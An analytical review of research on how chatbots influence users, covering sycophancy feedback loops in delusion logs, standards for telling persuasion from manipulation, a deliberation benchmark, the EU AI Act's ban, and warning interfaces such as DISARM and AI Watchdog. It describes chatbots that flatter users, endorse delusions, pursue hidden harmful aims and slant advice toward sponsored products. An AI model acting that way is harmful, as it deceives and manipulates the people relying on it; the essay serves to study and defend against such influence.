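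The evidence that people barely moved is weak. Debating the standard chatbot changed ratings by 0.12 points more than reading a statement did (95% confidence interval −0.22 to +0.46). The upper end is equivalent to about 12 points on a slider from 0 to 100, as large as many effects in the randomised trials. The measure also doesn't record the direction of change, so someone who became more opposed to the chatbot's view counts the same as someone who moved towards it.

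The researchers conclude that personalisation amplifies the shifts on both sides. But in a direct comparison of the two debate groups, the personalised chatbot moved only 0.29 points more than the standard one (interval about −0.05 to +0.62). For people, the difference was 0.06 points (about −0.32 to +0.43). Personalisation may well make a chatbot yield more, but this experiment was too small to establish that.

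### The same loop in ordinary conversations

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for feedback in the conversations of 505 people who weren't selected for having been harmed. A language model scored each turn for sycophancy, which on the user's side meant excessive praise of the chatbot or unwarranted agreement with it. The paper then predicted each side's score from both sides' previous scores. When the user's score was one point higher, the chatbot's next score was 0.15 points higher. In the other direction, the increase was 0.06 points.

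Both numbers are positive, so each side's flattery predicted more flattery from the other. The user's influence looks stronger, as it did in the first message after a delusional one. But the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because 90% of user scores were at the minimum, which made a one-point rise much more unusual for a user than for a chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-4o playing the users. The chatbot's influence on the user was the same, but the user's influence on the chatbot became negative (−0.08), so the chatbot became less flattering after the simulated user flattered it. A model fitted to the simulated conversations would therefore have shown a loop that dampens itself, whereas the loop with real people reinforced itself. This is a serious problem for safety filters that researchers have tested only on simulated users.

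### Why a good fit doesn't show the cause

A chatbot's delusional messages help predict the user's, but this doesn't show what the same user would have written after a different reply. The prediction could succeed for several reasons even if the chatbot had no influence on the user, or less than the estimates imply.

**A third factor may affect both the user's and the chatbot's messages.** A user who hasn't slept for three days may write more delusional messages, and the chatbot may echo them. The topic can have the same effect. Suppose someone uses one chat for spreadsheets and another for a theory that the chatbot is conscious. The model has a separate baseline for each person but not for each conversation, so it has to attribute the long run of delusional messages in the second chat to the influence of earlier messages. This probably inflates the estimate of the chatbot's influence on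 itself especially, because that influence lasts longest in the model. Adding a baseline for each conversation would be an easy way to check this.

**The labels are not independent.** The labeller read the preceding messages before judging each new one. It needs that context to understand a reply such as "I knew it" after the chatbot has announced that it is conscious. But a delusional chatbot message may also make the labeller more likely to flag an ambiguous user reply, such as "tell me more", and that error would look like the chatbot influencing the user.

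**Random labelling errors can also look like influence.** The one-way test works only if the model accounts for what the user had already written. Suppose 15% of user messages are truly delusional, and the chatbot endorses 60% of those and 10% of the others but has no effect on the user. Given the labeller's error rates, about 19% of the endorsed messages labelled harmless would really be delusional, compared with 2% of the unendorsed ones. The chatbot's reply would therefore contain information about the user's beliefs that the label had missed, and would help predict the user's next message without influencing it. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the labels as free of error.

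**The sample consists of people who came to harm.** The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Someone who dismissed a strange idea their chatbot endorsed and ended the chat is unlikely to be in the data. The estimates may describe these 19 people well but greatly overstate how strongly a typical user would respond.

It is also hard to tell from the logs what effect sycophancy has. Moore, Anthis and colleagues found signs of it in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, which leaves few messages without it for comparison. Even when a transcript is full of agreement, the chatbot may not have reinforced the user's view. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) randomly assigned 1,500 people to make decisions with or without a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, yet it brought the choices of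 people with opposite leanings closer together.

### Getting more out of the logs

Researchers can test the two paths that end at the chatbot without human participants. They can replace one of the chatbot's delusional replies in a real log with a sober one, keep everything else the same, and have the model write its next reply many times. The change in how often it endorses the delusion would show how much the earlier reply mattered. This requires the original model with its original instructions and stored memories, which may no longer be available.

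The chatbot's effect on the user is harder to estimate, but it helps that a language model's replies are partly random. At the same point in a conversation, the chatbot could have endorsed the user's delusion or not. By regenerating each reply many times, researchers could estimate the chance of an endorsement at that point. They could then compare users who received one with users who had the same chance but didn't. This would remove much of the bias from third causes, because the user's state of mind affects the chatbot's reply only through what the chatbot can access. The method would work only where the chance was not close to zero or one.

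### Changing the chatbot's agreement midway

A new experiment could answer the question more directly. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) suggest randomising the chatbot's message at a chosen turn, after the conversation has developed. They explain that assigning people to an agreeable or a neutral chatbot at the start isn't enough to isolate the effect of a later reply. In their example, a therapist and an internet troll both talk to a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms it down and the troll provokes it. Comparing the rude messages each received with how they felt afterwards would mix the effect of rudeness with the difference between a therapist and a troll.

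To study the effect of agreement, researchers could have people discuss an everyday decision with a chatbot, such as whether to invest more money. All the chatbots would follow the same instructions for five exchanges. In the sixth reply, a randomly chosen half would endorse the user's view, and the other half would acknowledge it without agreeing. All of them would then return to their original instructions. The two groups would have had similar conversations before the sixth reply, so if their later messages or final ratings differed by more than chance would produce, the difference would be an effect of that reply.

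The researchers would also see how long the effect lasts. They should compare this with a simulation of the whole fitted model, not just with the half-life of 0.81 turns, because the feedback loop should make the total effect last longer than the direct one. If the effect were as small as the one estimated from the delusion logs (a rise from 5% to 8% in the next message), the study would need nearly 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

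In another version, the chatbot would keep agreeing for the rest of the conversation. This would measure the effect of the whole feedback loop, which matters more to a company deciding how its product should behave, but it wouldn't show which reply changed the user's view. In either version, the agreeing replies should match the others in length, warmth and factual content. Otherwise, as Fresh and Shin warn, the experiment would also measure the effects of whatever else changed along with the agreement.

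Mehta and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to run this experiment by endorsing delusions, but researchers could compare two cautious responses, such as contradicting a delusional claim and gently changing the subject. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting delusions is often ineffective, so it is unclear which response is better. If users recovered sooner with one response than with the other, that would show that the chatbot's behaviour affects the course of a delusion.

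## Telling legitimate influence from manipulation

Suppose Ana and Ben each start at 35 on the statement about risky investments. The chatbot tells Ana that a broad mix of shares has usually grown faster than a savings account over 20 years, and that its value can fall by half in a crash. It tells Ben that he has a rare feel for markets and that people like him seldom lose. Both end at 50, so each has a belief shift of +15, even though Ana has learned something true and flattery has misled Ben.

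More precise ratings wouldn't separate the two cases. Judging Ben's shift to be bad would also require knowing how the chatbot persuaded him, whether his new belief is more accurate, what the chatbot was trying to achieve, or what he would think of the change if he knew how it came about. Each corresponds to a different standard for legitimate influence.

### Four standards for the same conversation

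A process standard treats influence as legitimate if it gives people reasons they can inspect. El-Sayed and colleagues call this rational persuasion, and define it as relying on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Ana can look up the returns and decide how much a crash would matter to her, while Ben has only a compliment to go on. Many philosophers consider manipulation wrong in itself because it fails to respect a person's autonomy, so Ben would have a complaint even if he lost nothing.

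A tool can apply this standard during a conversation, but a chatbot can also mislead people with true statements. If Ana's chatbot had told her about the returns and left out the crashes, every sentence would still have passed a fact check. A tool would also have to look for omissions, perhaps by comparing the replies with a list of points that a fair adviser would raise. Long replies are another problem, since AI systems seem to persuade largely by supplying more information than people have time to check. An appeal to emotion is not a reliable sign of manipulation. A chatbot that asks Ben how he would feel about losing his rent money is appealing to fear, but the question is relevant to his decision.

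Influence could instead be judged by its outcome, counting as good if it leaves people with more accurate beliefs or better choices. The statement on the slider has no correct answer, because the value of a risky investment depends on a person's debts and when they will need the money. A tool would need narrower questions, such as how often a particular kind of fund has lost money over five years, and would have to check whether people's answers became more accurate.

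It would also have to separate good advice from luck. If shares rise next year, Ben will profit from a mistake, and if they fall, Ana will lose money despite reasoning well. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded, for good reasons, to feed a child a nutritious meal and can't know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. It is fairer to judge a choice by what the user and the chatbot could have known at the time.

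A hidden incentive, such as a commission on every share sold, gives users a reason to distrust a chatbot's advice, but it doesn't settle whether the influence was bad. What the chatbot told Ana is true whether or not someone earns a commission. Ben's chatbot may have no incentive, and may flatter him only because its training rewarded replies that people liked. Hidden aims need not be harmful either, since Shen and colleagues gave some of their chatbots prosocial hidden aims. A transcript rarely reveals an incentive, so an auditor would need the chatbot's instructions and the company's contracts, or would have to compare its recommendations with those of a chatbot that has nothing to sell.

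To help judge whether the influence was legitimate, researchers could tell Ana and Ben exactly what the chatbot did and ask whether they stand by their new ratings. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* use a similar idea, describing manipulation as leading people to decisions they might not have made if fully aware of the influences on them. Consent given in advance can also matter. In one of the guidelines' examples, a language course that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative because it uses them openly and the learner freely agrees.

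This standard has the advantage of leaving the judgement to the user, but influence can also produce the user's endorsement. If a chatbot convinces someone that they are brilliant, they may happily approve of how it did so. Telling people about manipulation also influences them, and could make them reject good arguments along with bad ones. Researchers also couldn't treat a later fall in Ben's rating as a rejection of the chatbot's methods, because the effects of persuasion usually fade anyway. They would have to explain those methods to a randomly chosen half of the chatbot's users and compare their later ratings with those of the other half.

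The process standard is the most practical of the four for a tool that works during the conversation. A known incentive is a good reason to look harder for omissions. Outcomes and endorsements come too late for a live display, but they are more useful for checking whether users have reason to mind the replies a tool flags.

### Deliberation as a benchmark

Judging how a chatbot persuades in each conversation is slow, and people disagree about what counts as a good reason. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) avoids this by comparing a chatbot's average influence with that of a process many people already consider fair.

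In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, a random sample of citizens rates a set of policy proposals. They read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree with them, question competing experts, and then rate the proposals again. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with a total of 2,460 participants. Twenty-nine proposals concerned US policy on taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The other 36 came from a forum organised with Meta on how chatbots should behave.

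They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The models were not told to persuade anyone, and their only standing instruction in the policy discussions was not to reveal which model they were. The policy discussions lasted ten minutes on average. Everyone rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after their conversation.

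| | US policy | Chatbot behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in a person's rating, ignoring direction | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| People who said the chatbot had changed their views | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Association with the polls, after discussing the topic | p = 0.02 | p = 0.01 |
| Association with the polls, after discussing travel | p = 0.46 | p = 0.26 |
| Change in the standard deviation of ratings | +0.11 | +0.10 |

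The association is between each proposal's average shift after the chatbot conversations and its average shift in the original poll. In both sets, proposals that gained more support through deliberation also tended to gain more through conversations with a chatbot.

The p-values are evidence that the association is unlikely to be chance, but they don't measure how strong it is. An ordinary correlation test on 29 and 36 independent proposals would give these p-values if the correlations were about 0.4, which would account for less than a fifth of the variation between proposals. If the test allowed for similar proposals moving together, the correlations would probably have to be higher to give the same p-values. Hewitt and colleagues point out that noise in both lists weakens the measured association, so the true one is probably stronger.

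Hewitt and colleagues call the models' influence broadly desirable because of how they believe deliberative polls work. In their view, people with opposing politics can accept the procedure without agreeing on where it should lead, and participants meet facts and arguments they would otherwise have missed. They also believe that participants who change their minds do so mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse. If chatbots move opinion in a similar pattern, Hewitt and colleagues regard that as initial evidence in the chatbots' favour, which further evidence could overturn.

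They also conclude that the association comes from discussing the topic, since it didn't appear among people who talked about travel. That is plausible, but the travel group was only a third as large, so its averages were about 1.7 times as noisy and a real association would have been harder to detect. Subtracting the travel group's change on each proposal before comparing the results with the polls would be more convincing.

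### What agreement on average can hide

A constant difference between the two lists doesn't affect their correlation. Suppose deliberation moved three proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points, and a chatbot moved them by +3, +2 and +1. The correlation would be 1, although the chatbot pushed people towards every proposal, including the one that deliberation made less popular. Hewitt and colleagues describe the influence they found as aligned in direction with the polls. To establish that, they would also need to count how many proposals moved the same way in both.

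Averages can also hide opposite effects on different people. If deliberation moves everyone up by 0.5 points, while a chatbot moves supporters up by 2 and an equal number of opponents down by 1, the average change is 0.5 points in both cases. The chatbot, however, may simply have told both groups they were right.

Some results suggest that something like this happened. The spread of opinion grew after the chatbot conversations, whereas it had shrunk by 0.13 in the original polls. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't detectably change after the chats (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one possible explanation, but they didn't test it. The growth in spread may also have little to do with the discussions, since the difference from the travel group was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Nor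 does deliberation always bring people together. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses two large online polls spanning 32 countries and finds that opinions converged on some issues and diverged on others.

Hewitt and colleagues repeated their comparison within each political party and among people with similar starting views, and the association remained, which is somewhat reassuring. But the correlation within each group would also be unchanged if a chatbot moved supporters up by the same amount on every proposal and opponents down by the same amount. The check could therefore miss the kind of flattery that might explain the wider spread. It also provides little evidence about people who are unusually lonely or trusting, who may be the easiest to manipulate.

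A good overall result can also hide a bad one on a single topic. For example, one proposal is that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve their experience, even without informing them. A developer could profit from a shift towards that view, and one suspicious result among 65 would barely affect the correlation. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large divergence from the polls, and consider those that benefit the model's developer especially worrying.

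There were no significant overall differences between the six models on any topic after correction for the number of tests. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed a model that was biased on one subject.

In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that a model could move people in the same direction as deliberation while using faulty arguments or presenting only one side. Ben's chatbot would do well on the benchmark if deliberation also made people keener on shares, even if it had persuaded them by these methods.

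The benchmark depends on the assumption that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly for good reasons. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, tested this by recording who said what to whom at a nationally representative event. Most of the change came from persuasion between individuals rather than gains in knowledge, which weakens the claim that deliberation works by informing people. But only well-justified arguments made in direct exchanges consistently predicted change, which supports the claim that people were responding to reasons.

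Hewitt and colleagues list further limits. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, all the data come from the United States, and a poll goes out of date as the facts change. A chatbot might also inform people better than the poll did, and the benchmark would then penalise it for the improvement. For reasons like these, they advise companies not to train models to match the polls. They treat a correlation near or below zero as a warning to investigate, but don't consider a correlation of 1 ideal.

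The benchmark is a reasonable way to screen a product for political influence that needs a closer look. It can't be used to judge a single conversation, or advice on a personal decision such as whether Ana should buy shares, because no deliberative poll has covered that question.

### What the EU's ban requires

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an authority has to establish four things:

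1. Someone has put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

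A plausible causal link must also connect the techniques to the behaviour and the behaviour to the harm. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding, and authorities have to assess each case individually.

The law combines a process standard with an outcome standard. The ban doesn't require intent, since the guidelines also cover systems that pick up manipulative techniques in training. According to *Recital 29* of the Act, a technique can count as manipulative even if people notice it, provided that they can't control or resist it. But manipulation without significant harm falls outside the ban. The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking.

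A tactic detector could provide evidence of manipulative techniques, though its error rate limits how reliable that evidence is. Scores read from a model's activations could at most support that evidence by showing what the model was inclined to do.

Randomised trials can help show whether the techniques changed people's decisions. The comparison group should use the same chatbot without the suspect technique, because a comparison with no chatbot would also include the effect of lawful persuasion. Purchases and donations are better evidence than slider ratings, since the law concerns decisions. Group averages reveal little about any one user, but they are useful because authorities should consider the average individual in the targeted group under the guidelines. Authorities can also consider specific people when the manipulation is highly personalised. They don't have to wait for the effect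 to occur if scientific evidence shows that it is likely, so a trial conducted before a product's launch could count as evidence.

None of these measurements establishes significant harm, for which an authority would need evidence about lost savings, debt or damaged health. Under the guidelines, it should consider how severe, widespread and reversible the harm is, and how vulnerable the affected people are. A follow-up survey might show that Ben's enthusiasm for shares wore off within months, but if he had already put his pension into them, the loss could be permanent. If he never invested anything, his 15-point shift would not by itself meet the legal test, even if the chatbot had flattered him heavily.

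It is hard to tell how much evidence an authority would demand in practice. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action to enforce them.

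## Showing users the influence while they talk

An authority enforcing a ban needs time to collect evidence, and by then the user may already have invested the money. A display beside the chat could warn them before they decide. Two randomised trials from 2026 found that warnings during a conversation can weaken a chatbot's influence. In a shopping experiment from the same year, "Sponsored" labels made no clear difference.

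### When to warn and how much to show

Users can learn about manipulative tactics before they start chatting, which psychologists call prebunking and liken to vaccination. Everyone gets the same lesson, so it doesn't require software to detect manipulation, but users have to remember it and spot the tactics themselves. A warning during the conversation points to a particular reply, which leaves the user less to work out, but a detector has to pick the reply and the warning interrupts the user. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings much less often when they appeared at a quiet moment instead of in the middle of a task. In a chat, that moment probably comes after the user has read a reply and before they start typing.

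In an early version of Smith and colleagues' interface, the first notice sometimes appeared before participants had finished reading the reply it was about. A panel beside the chat listed every tactic so far, with excerpts, but participants found it overwhelming and rarely used it. They paid more attention to small tags under individual replies, which they could read without clicking anything. Most wanted to know about manipulation without repeated interruptions.

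The final version of the interface, called DISARM, tags individual replies and summarizes the whole conversation, and it interrupts the user only once. A tag shows users which sentence to reread. The summary can reveal a pattern that a tag on a single reply can't, such as a compliment before every request for money, where any one compliment would be harmless. Users still need the tags because the summary doesn't show them which claim to doubt.

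### What DISARM shows and what it changed

After the chatbot's third reply, a notice appears in the middle of the screen. It warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). Tags also appear under earlier replies that used a tactic, so users can see that the manipulation started before the warning. After a short tutorial, the interface stays in the background.

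From then on, the interface tags every reply that uses a tactic. If the user clicks on a tagged reply, the interface highlights the manipulative phrase and names the tactic. It also explains in a sentence how the tactic may be working on the reader and describes the hidden aim it may serve. Other replies with the same kind of pressure stay highlighted while the rest dim.

The summary looks like a nutrition label. It shows the share of replies that used a tactic, lists the tactics and hidden aims so far, and notes what a healthier assistant would have done. It usually appears as a small button in the corner, which grows and wiggles when the chatbot uses another tactic.

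In the trial, 488 people in the United States sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Smith and colleagues randomly assigned 238 of them to use DISARM and 250 to use an ordinary chat window. Each person sent seven to ten messages. The ratings of the chatbot and its advice are on scales from 1 to 7:

| | Ordinary chat | DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift towards the hidden aim (points out of 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
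| Rise in confidence in the belief (points out of 100) | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| The chatbot had good intentions | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| The chatbot was ethical | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| The chatbot was reliable | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| The chatbot was capable | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| The advice was biased | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| I plan to act on the advice | 4.2 | 3.2 |

After adjusting for differences between topics, the gap in belief shift is 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). Smith and colleagues describe this as 78% less belief shift, but the percentage is less certain than the gap. The program offered people topics on which their first ratings of belief and confidence were low, so regression to the mean would probably have raised both ratings somewhat. If it accounted for 3 points of the shift in each group, DISARM would have removed nearly all of the chatbot's effect. A group that talked to a neutral chatbot would have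 shown how much of the rise to subtract.

Individual shifts also varied a lot around the average. If the shifts in each group follow a bell curve, about 30% of DISARM users still moved 15 points or more towards the hidden aim, compared with about half of those in the ordinary chat.

Confidence rose equally in both groups, so users couldn't have told from how certain they felt whether the chatbot had influenced them. But this doesn't necessarily mean the display failed. On average, DISARM users' beliefs moved only slightly, and it can be reasonable to become surer of a belief after recognizing that an argument against it is bad.

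Smith and colleagues then told everyone about the manipulation and the chatbot's hidden aim, and asked about the advice again. People from the ordinary chat lowered their rating of its accuracy from 4.9 to 3.9, still slightly above the 3.8 that DISARM users had given before they learned the aim. Marking the tactics during the conversation therefore seems to have lowered ratings at least as much as a full explanation afterwards. However, some people may have kept their second rating close to the first to avoid looking inconsistent.

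### How people answered the chatbot

Smith and colleagues sorted the 1,927 messages from DISARM users into 16 kinds of response, in five categories. Some messages fit more than one category. A positive correlation for a kind of response means that people who responded that way more often tended to move further towards the hidden aim.

| Category | Kinds of response | Share of messages | Correlation with belief shift |
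|---|---|---|---|
| Going along | Continuing normally; giving a short, passive reply | 40.5% | +0.28 |
| Disputing the content | Questioning the logic; citing their own situation or values; giving a counterexample; asking for sources | 28.4% | −0.13 |
| Redirecting the chatbot | Asking for specifics; declining a suggestion; asking for another perspective; telling it to drop an argument or framing | 24.0% | −0.13 |
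| Reacting emotionally | Expressing disbelief; expressing discomfort; responding with hostility | 7.0% | −0.22 |
| Confronting its motives | Pointing out a pattern of steering; asking whether it is manipulating them; ordering it to stop | 4.6% | −0.08 |

Users disputed the chatbot's claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives. Someone who says "Provide citations" can test a claim without proving that the chatbot has a hidden aim, whereas a chatbot accused of manipulation can simply deny it. But the correlations don't show that arguing protects people because, as Smith and colleagues point out, those who were harder to persuade from the start may also have argued more.

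They conclude that awareness of manipulation did not always lead to active resistance. The 40.5% is weak evidence for this, because it includes messages people sent before any disclosure appeared, which made up two or three of the roughly eight messages each user sent. Sorting the messages from the ordinary chat in the same way would show whether the disclosures changed how people replied.

### What perfect labels leave untested

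Before each reply in DISARM, the manipulative chatbot chose at most one tactic and one hidden aim, and the interface displayed those choices as labels. The trial therefore estimates how much a display could help if its labels were correct. A browser tool would have to guess the labels from the text, so its benefit would probably be smaller.

The chatbot also had instructions to back off when a user resisted. If the disclosures made people object more, the chatbot may have manipulated them less for the rest of the conversation, which could explain part of the 12-point gap. Comparing how many tactics it used in each group after the third reply would help settle this. A commercial chatbot might instead respond to resistance by switching to a subtler approach.

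It is also unclear which part of the interface caused the effect. The notice alone might have been enough, since people who read that a chatbot could be manipulative have good reason to discount its advice. They also know which answer the researchers might hope for, and lose nothing by moving the slider back. Researchers could test this by showing a third group the notice without tags, and a fourth group the notice with tags on randomly chosen replies. If random tags worked as well as correct ones, users would be responding to the suggestion of manipulation rather than to the explanation in the tags.

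The trial's most important gap is that everyone in it talked to a manipulative chatbot, so a display that made people distrust every chatbot would have done very well. The trial can't show what happens when the warning is wrong, for example when a tag appears on the accurate figures about shares and crashes that Ana's chatbot gave her in the previous section.

In one experiment, a chatbot persuaded some people to choose a worse investment. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two providers of funds that tracked the same index. Because of the fees, one provider was better whatever the market did, but this was hard to see. Compared with no advice, the share of people choosing the better provider rose by 23.6 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by 29.3 points when a chatbot promoted the worse one.

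Now suppose a warning makes everyone ignore the chatbot. If the chatbot promotes the worse provider in one conversation out of ten, the warning prevents a loss of 0.1 × 29.3 = 2.9 points but also a gain of 0.9 × 23.6 = 21.2 points, so people make much worse choices overall. The warning would improve choices overall only if the chatbot promoted the worse provider more than about 45% of the time. Real warnings are weaker, but the example shows why a trial needs an honest chatbot as well as a manipulative one.

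### Warnings that users can dismiss

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, an animated dog that uses a real detector. The dog sleeps when there is no conversation, sits and watches during one, and barks when the detector flags a reply. The user then sees the suspected tactic and a question about the exchange. The question, which a language model writes to fit the conversation, doesn't tell users what to decide.

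The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to five groups of 30. One group had no dog. Two groups read a briefing on the five tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. In the remaining two groups, the dog barked during the conversation. One group could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a response before continuing.

All participants used the same scripted chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation about social media. They had to make a choice after each of its ten manipulative replies. In one case, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, and participants could check both hotels on Google. They could also flag any reply they found manipulative.

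| Group | Followed the chatbot's steer | Flagged manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warnings that required a written response | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the group with dismissable warnings differed significantly from the group with no warnings. The gap was 18 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 8 to 28. The gap was larger for the hotel choice. Half of the people without warnings chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the warnings.

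The researchers had expected written responses to work best, because earlier studies found that making people stop and think reduces their reliance on AI in one-off decisions. In this study, people had to stop and write a response about 13 times in 28 replies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that this may have used up the attention people needed to judge the replies, or that people wrote justifications for what they already wanted to do. They didn't test either explanation. The written responses also had no minimum length, so users could dismiss the dog by typing one word.

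The two groups with barking dogs differ by 9 points, but the interval runs from about −1 to +20, so we shouldn't conclude that written responses make warnings worse. A study would need nearly 80 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point difference. The trial does make it unlikely that a written response adds a large benefit.

The evidence on timing is just as uncertain. Dismissable warnings did 6 points better than the simple briefing, with an interval from about −4 to +17. Both briefings narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. A briefing is easy to give and raises no false alarms, so abandoning it because of this trial would be premature.

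With 30 people per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 15 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Significant effects in small trials tend to be overestimates, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance. The true benefit of dismissable warnings may therefore be well below 18 points.

Following the steer wasn't always a mistake, either. For eight of the ten choices, people accepted or declined a suggestion. Someone who accepts a sensible idea after a compliment may have ignored the compliment. The researchers also counted 54 unanswered choices at the end of the tasks as resistance, although some people may have left them unanswered because they were tired.

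### Recognising influence and resisting it

The dismissible warnings changed what participants chose but didn't make them noticeably better at identifying manipulation. The typical participant in every group flagged nothing, and 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative reply.

Flagging is a poor measure of recognition, though. The people who had to write responses flagged only two of the 300 scripted manipulative replies they received, although the dog had barked at nearly nine in ten of them. They can hardly have missed these warnings, and they probably saw no reason to flag replies the dog had already barked at.

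The questionnaire at the end is better evidence. People rated how present manipulative patterns had been, from 1 (very absent) to 7 (very present). The average was 3.1 with dismissable warnings and 3.5 with none. Chance could explain this difference, but the warnings are unlikely to have raised the average by more than about a third of a point. They apparently didn't leave people with a stronger sense that the chatbot had manipulated them.

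The warnings may have prompted people to look at the options again. Someone who checks a hotel's price and rating can reject the hotel without forming a view about the chatbot. That would be a good outcome, because people can make better decisions without learning to classify the chatbot's tactics.

Another explanation is that the barking made people more hesitant about everything. The dog barked about four times per person at replies that were supposed to be harmless, and some harmless replies also led to choices. Comparing those choices between groups would show whether the warnings also led people to reject good suggestions. This comparison matters more than the flags, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues do not report it.

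In a shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, about 400 people chose a book with the help of a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. About 400 others used the same kind of chatbot, but read beforehand that it would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them. In the first group, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, compared with 55.5% of those who got the notice and labels. If people had picked at random, about 20% would have chosen one.

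The 5.7-point difference could be due to chance, since a rough confidence interval runs from a 12-point drop to a 1-point rise, but the labels may have helped somewhat. The two groups also came from separate recruitment rounds in January and February 2026, which makes the comparison weaker than one within a single trial.

The labels did improve recognition. Salvi and colleagues asked people which books the chatbot had favoured and calculated the share of their answers that were correct, counting people who had noticed no bias as zero. This share rose from 17.9% to 35.1%, which is still surprisingly low for people who had seen labels on the books. They may not have regarded openly sponsored recommendations as bias. Salvi and colleagues prefer another explanation, that people read the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments.

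The labels were also in the wrong place to reveal much of the persuasion. The chatbot added caveats and warnings to its descriptions of unsponsored books more often than to those of sponsored ones (a gap of 55 percentage points), and conversations with more of this one-sided caution were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. A label beside the sponsored book doesn't alert users to slanted descriptions of the other books, though tags on individual phrases, like those in DISARM, could. The chatbot also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

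The shoppers may not have had good reason to resist, because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average. When people could exchange their book for a dollar, about a third in every group kept it. After people learned which books were sponsored and how the chatbot had promoted them, the share who wanted to keep theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. The drop was the same among people who had seen the labels, so they must have learned something from the later explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

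People follow a chatbot with a disclosed interest even when it costs them money. In one version of their experiment, Greubel and colleagues told investors that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that the bank had a financial interest in their choice of provider. This made no detectable difference to the chatbot's influence. The disclosure didn't reveal which provider was worse, and half of the chatbots promoted the better one, so investors could not have reliably protected themselves by ignoring the advice. Smith and colleagues cite older research in which disclosing a conflict of interest backfired because people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

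Unlike these disclosures, DISARM pointed to specific phrases and explained what they might do to the reader. That may be why it worked better, but the results are hard to compare because moving a slider is easier than giving up a book, and "manipulative" is a much harsher word than "sponsored". A trial that tested both kinds of disclosure on the same chatbot and measured the same choices would be more informative.

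### Displays of trust and of the user's profile

*VizTrust* (Wang, Tulk Jesso and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a user trusts a chatbot. After each user message, four language-model agents rate signs of trust in the chatbot's competence, integrity, benevolence and predictability from 1 to 7. For example, asking the chatbot to verify its sources counts against trust in its integrity. A dashboard plots the ratings over the conversation, along with the user's emotions, politeness and engagement.

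The dashboard is for designers and stays blank until the conversation ends, because users who saw the ratings might change what they write. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a case study of a therapy chatbot, but the study doesn't test whether such ratings protect users. A company could also use the ratings to increase its influence over users. In Communications of the ACM's *AIs Capture Trust Cues*, Wang suggests that an AI tutor could adjust its tone when a student's trust wavers. This helps the student if the tutor is right, but it could also weaken the student's useful doubt about a wrong answer.

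TalkTuner shows users the chatbot's current guesses about them in a panel beside the chat, with a confidence percentage for each. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read a user's likely age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of an open Llama 2 model. Users can correct a guess, which changes the model's activations, and then have the chatbot answer again.

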